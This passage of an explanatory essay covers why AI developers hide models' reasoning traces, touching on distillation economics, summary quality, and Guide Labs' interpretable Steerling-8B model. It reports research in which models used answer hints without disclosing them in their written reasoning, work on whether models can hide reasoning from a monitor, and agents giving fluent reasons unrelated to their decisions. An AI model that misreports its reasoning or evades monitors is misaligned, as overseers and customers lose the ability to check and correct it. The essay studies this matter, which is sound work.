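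OpenAI responded in less than three weeks by showing much fuller summaries for its o3-mini model. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the earlier summaries gave only a high-level overview, so developers struggled to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts. An OpenAI representative told eWeek that the raw reasoning stayed hidden because it was hard to understand. An extra processing step simplified it, removed anything unsafe and translated it into the user's language. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* reports that some users complained this was still only a summary.

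OpenAI responded quickly to a rival's product by improving how it presented o3-mini's reasoning. It didn't say that it had retrained the model to reason more clearly. DeepSeek had done something like that retraining with R1, by rewarding the model for sticking to one language.

### Anthropic and Google hide theirs too

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning, as DeepSeek's model did. The Claude 4 models that followed in May returned a summary instead, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

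Google also stopped showing the full reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that developers on Google's forum called this a massive regression. They had used the reasoning to find out why the model failed and to tune agents that carry out long tasks, and one said they now had to guess.

Google's Logan Kilpatrick answered them in the forum thread *Massive Regression*. He agreed that the raw reasoning was clearly valuable and said Google could explore bringing it back to its tool for developers. He could imagine it becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as they do more complex work. But he said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, and that summaries made a better product for them.

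More than a year later, developers still can't see Gemini's internal reasoning. Google offers only summaries, according to documentation that uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples. Anthropic has become more restrictive. A separate model writes its summaries, and customers of its newer models get them only if they ask. Several of those models may refuse a request to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

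OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that customers must request summaries of a model's reasoning and may have to verify their organization first. The cloud company Vercel also lets customers request summaries, and its documentation uses the newer GPT-6 Astra as an example. But in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers reported that some summaries came back empty, which makes them a poor record for an auditor. Another thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, says that OpenAI does, however, give full access to the reasoning of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

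Customers pay for all this hidden text. In one example from OpenAI's documentation, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer can't read 86% of the output it pays for. If businesses were willing to leave over this, at least one of the three companies should have found it profitable to reveal the text.

### Distillation

Developers have a strong reason to resist showing a model's written reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, points out that competitors can use it to train smaller, cheaper models that imitate the original. Training a model on the outputs of a better one is called distillation, and written reasoning is especially valuable for it because it shows how to reach an answer. According to VentureBeat, hiding the reasoning makes distillation much harder.

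DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with R1. One with 32 billion parameters got 72.6% on the 2024 version of the maths exam mentioned above. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, got 47.0%.

A developer can't easily show its model's reasoning to customers without helping its rivals, who can open accounts too. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from its best model (these numbers are invented). Showing the reasoning would increase sales by 2%, or $24 million a year, but it would also cost the developer $30 million by letting rivals catch up a month sooner. The developer would hide the reasoning, even though customers want it and showing it wouldn't affect accuracy. It would show the reasoning only if doing so increased sales by more than 2.5%.

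This loss adds to any legibility cost. If a developer trained a model to write reasoning that people could easily follow, rivals would probably find that reasoning easy to learn from too.

### Does the reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Customers may lose less than they think when a model's reasoning is hidden. Kambhampati argues that the text a model writes before its answer isn't a reliable guide to how it solved the problem. In several experiments, models trained on false reasoning with correct answers did about as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. The text can also be unreadable. He told VentureBeat that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem, and suggested, cynically, that OpenAI may have hidden its models' reasoning because people would notice how incoherent it was.

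Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this more directly in 2025. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint.

A model can use a hint without writing anything down, though, so this result may not apply to problems it can solve only by working through them in writing. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Scott Emmons, found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. That is encouraging for monitoring and for customers who want to know why an agent failed.

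A customer who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need the model's actual reasoning. Kambhampati compares a summary to the explanation a teacher gives after solving a problem with many false starts. A clean explanation is easier to check than the teacher's rough work, as long as it includes every step that matters. Google describes its summaries as insights into the reasoning, and Anthropic promises that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but neither company claims that its summaries preserve the mistakes. If the hidden reasoning contains a multiplication error and the summary leaves it out, the customer loses the best chance of catching it.

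### Steerling-8B and its price in capability

The startup Guide Labs sells built-in interpretability as an alternative. Its 8-billion-parameter language model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, can show which concepts contributed to each part of its output.

An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers and uses this list to score every possible next token. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning. Steerling has to build its list from separate parts. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the parts are about 33,000 known concepts, about 100,000 concepts that emerged in training, and a remainder for everything else. Guide Labs taught the model the known concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine, by labeling more than a trillion tokens of training text.

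If w is the list of weights for a particular token, that token's score is

k·w + u·w + ε·w,

where k is the sum of the known concepts, u the sum of the discovered ones, and ε the remainder. Because the score is a plain sum, each concept's contribution is exact.

In another invented example, a bank uses such a model on loan applications, and the word "refuse" gets a score of 5.0. Missed payments contribute 3.0, high debt contributes 1.2 and the remainder contributes 0.8. The bank could list missed payments and debt as its reasons, and could switch off a concept it didn't want the model to use. This would help with the problem of AI agents writing fluent reasons unrelated to their decisions. The concepts in this example account for 84% of the score. Guide Labs measured about the same share for Steerling, but its figure includes the discovered concepts, which people didn't define.

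Checking features is a form of explainability, and it helps only to a limited extent with legibility. If a model outputs 36 for five times nine, knowing that the concept of multiplication contributed to the answer doesn't reveal the mistake.

The concepts may also be less meaningful than their labels suggest. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. Guide Labs has some evidence against this, since removing the remainder had only a small effect on several tests. But that doesn't show that each concept represents only what its label describes. The concept labeled "missed payments" might also carry information about the applicant's neighborhood. Guide Labs calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model".

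The loss of capability is hard to judge from the benchmarks. The figures in the table come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The average covers seven tests, including the school arithmetic in the last column.

| Model | Training compute compared with Steerling | Average score | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | About 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 |
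| DeepSeek 7B | About 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | About 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 |

Steerling's average is about 11% below the average of the other six. But the models also differ in training data, design and compute, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability lowers scores. Guide Labs says that Steerling beat the models trained with similar amounts of compute. It did beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B, but LLaDA used about as much compute as those two and scored 10 points higher than Steerling.

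The company made a much better comparison in its full technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with and without the concepts at a range of sizes. The interpretable models were slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap stayed about the same across a thousandfold range of compute. The added parts are 4% of Steerling's parameters and would be less than 1% of a model as large as today's leading ones.

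If these results hold for the largest models, the loss from built-in interpretability would be small compared with the 20-point loss in the OpenAI experiment. But the dollar cost of making up that loss would grow with the training budget, because a constant gap like this means the interpretable model needs a constant percentage of extra compute to catch up. If it needed 20% more, a hypothetical figure, catching up would cost $200,000 on a $1 million training run and $200 million on a $1 billion one.

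There is little sign so far of regulated companies paying for general-purpose models with checking features. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Guide Labs' chief executive, Julius Adebayo (2024), promises auditable, steerable and understandable models, which ought to appeal to banks and hospitals. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced the company's first platform in June as an invitation-only research preview. Guide Labs doesn't seem to have named any customers. Chowdhry (2025) reports in *Guide Labs* that the company raised $9 million in December 2025, less than a tenth of what Harmonic had raised the month before. American bank supervisors left generative AI out of their new guidance on models, so the guidance gives banks no reason to switch to models like these.

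A bank that chose Steerling today would also be using a small model instead of one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It would lose far more ability from the difference in size than from the concepts. Only a developer with a very large budget could offer the concepts in a model of comparable size.

### Would a large developer train a legible model for regulated customers?

None of the three large developers seems to have said publicly that banks, hospitals or law firms influenced how it trained a model to make answers easier to check. The closest example is Anthropic's citations feature. Anthropic attributed the feature to customers' needs when announcing it, but didn't mention training a model for it. The companies may keep such influence private, but they have an obvious reason to advertise it to regulated customers.

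Benchmark scores are a more visible influence. OpenAI introduced o1 with results on maths, programming and science tests, and a comparison in which people chose between its answers and an older model's. None of these measured how many wrong answers a reader would notice. Speed is also a reason not to show the reasoning. Anthropic recommends leaving out reasoning summaries that users won't see, so that the answer starts to appear sooner.

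Regulated companies have found ways to use the models already on sale. Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box* describes companies building an "explainability layer" between an AI agent and their older systems. The layer labels the input data and uses methods such as SHAP to attach explanations to the output. Customers add this layer themselves, which reduces the pressure on developers to make their models legible. The approach also suits language models poorly, because SHAP works best with a short list of inputs. For a 2,000-word loan file, it might have to estimate how much each word contributed to the decision.

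A developer could instead sell a legible version only to the sectors that need it, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security agencies. Suppose training one costs $20 million, and 500 banks and hospitals each pay an extra $50,000 a year. The developer would make a profit on the $25 million a year it received. But if it replaced its main model three times a year, keeping the legible version up to date would cost $60 million a year. Anthropic's documentation already lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Customers might accept an older model to save money, but they would lose accuracy because of its age as well as the legibility training.

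Selling access to the existing reasoning would be much cheaper. A hospital is unlikely to build a rival model, and a contract could forbid it from sharing the reasoning. Anthropic used to offer something like this. As recently as spring 2026, its *Building with extended thinking* told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact the sales team. The current documentation no longer includes the offer, which suggests that few customers wanted it enough or that Anthropic became more worried about copying.

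The companies could also improve their summaries. Anthropic already runs a second model that rewrites Claude's hidden reasoning, much as Kim and Lee's translator rewrites a finished solution. If Anthropic trained this model to help people catch errors, it could charge banks and hospitals for checkable answers without making Claude less accurate or giving rivals the raw reasoning. It might also be able to reuse the rewriter with new versions of Claude.
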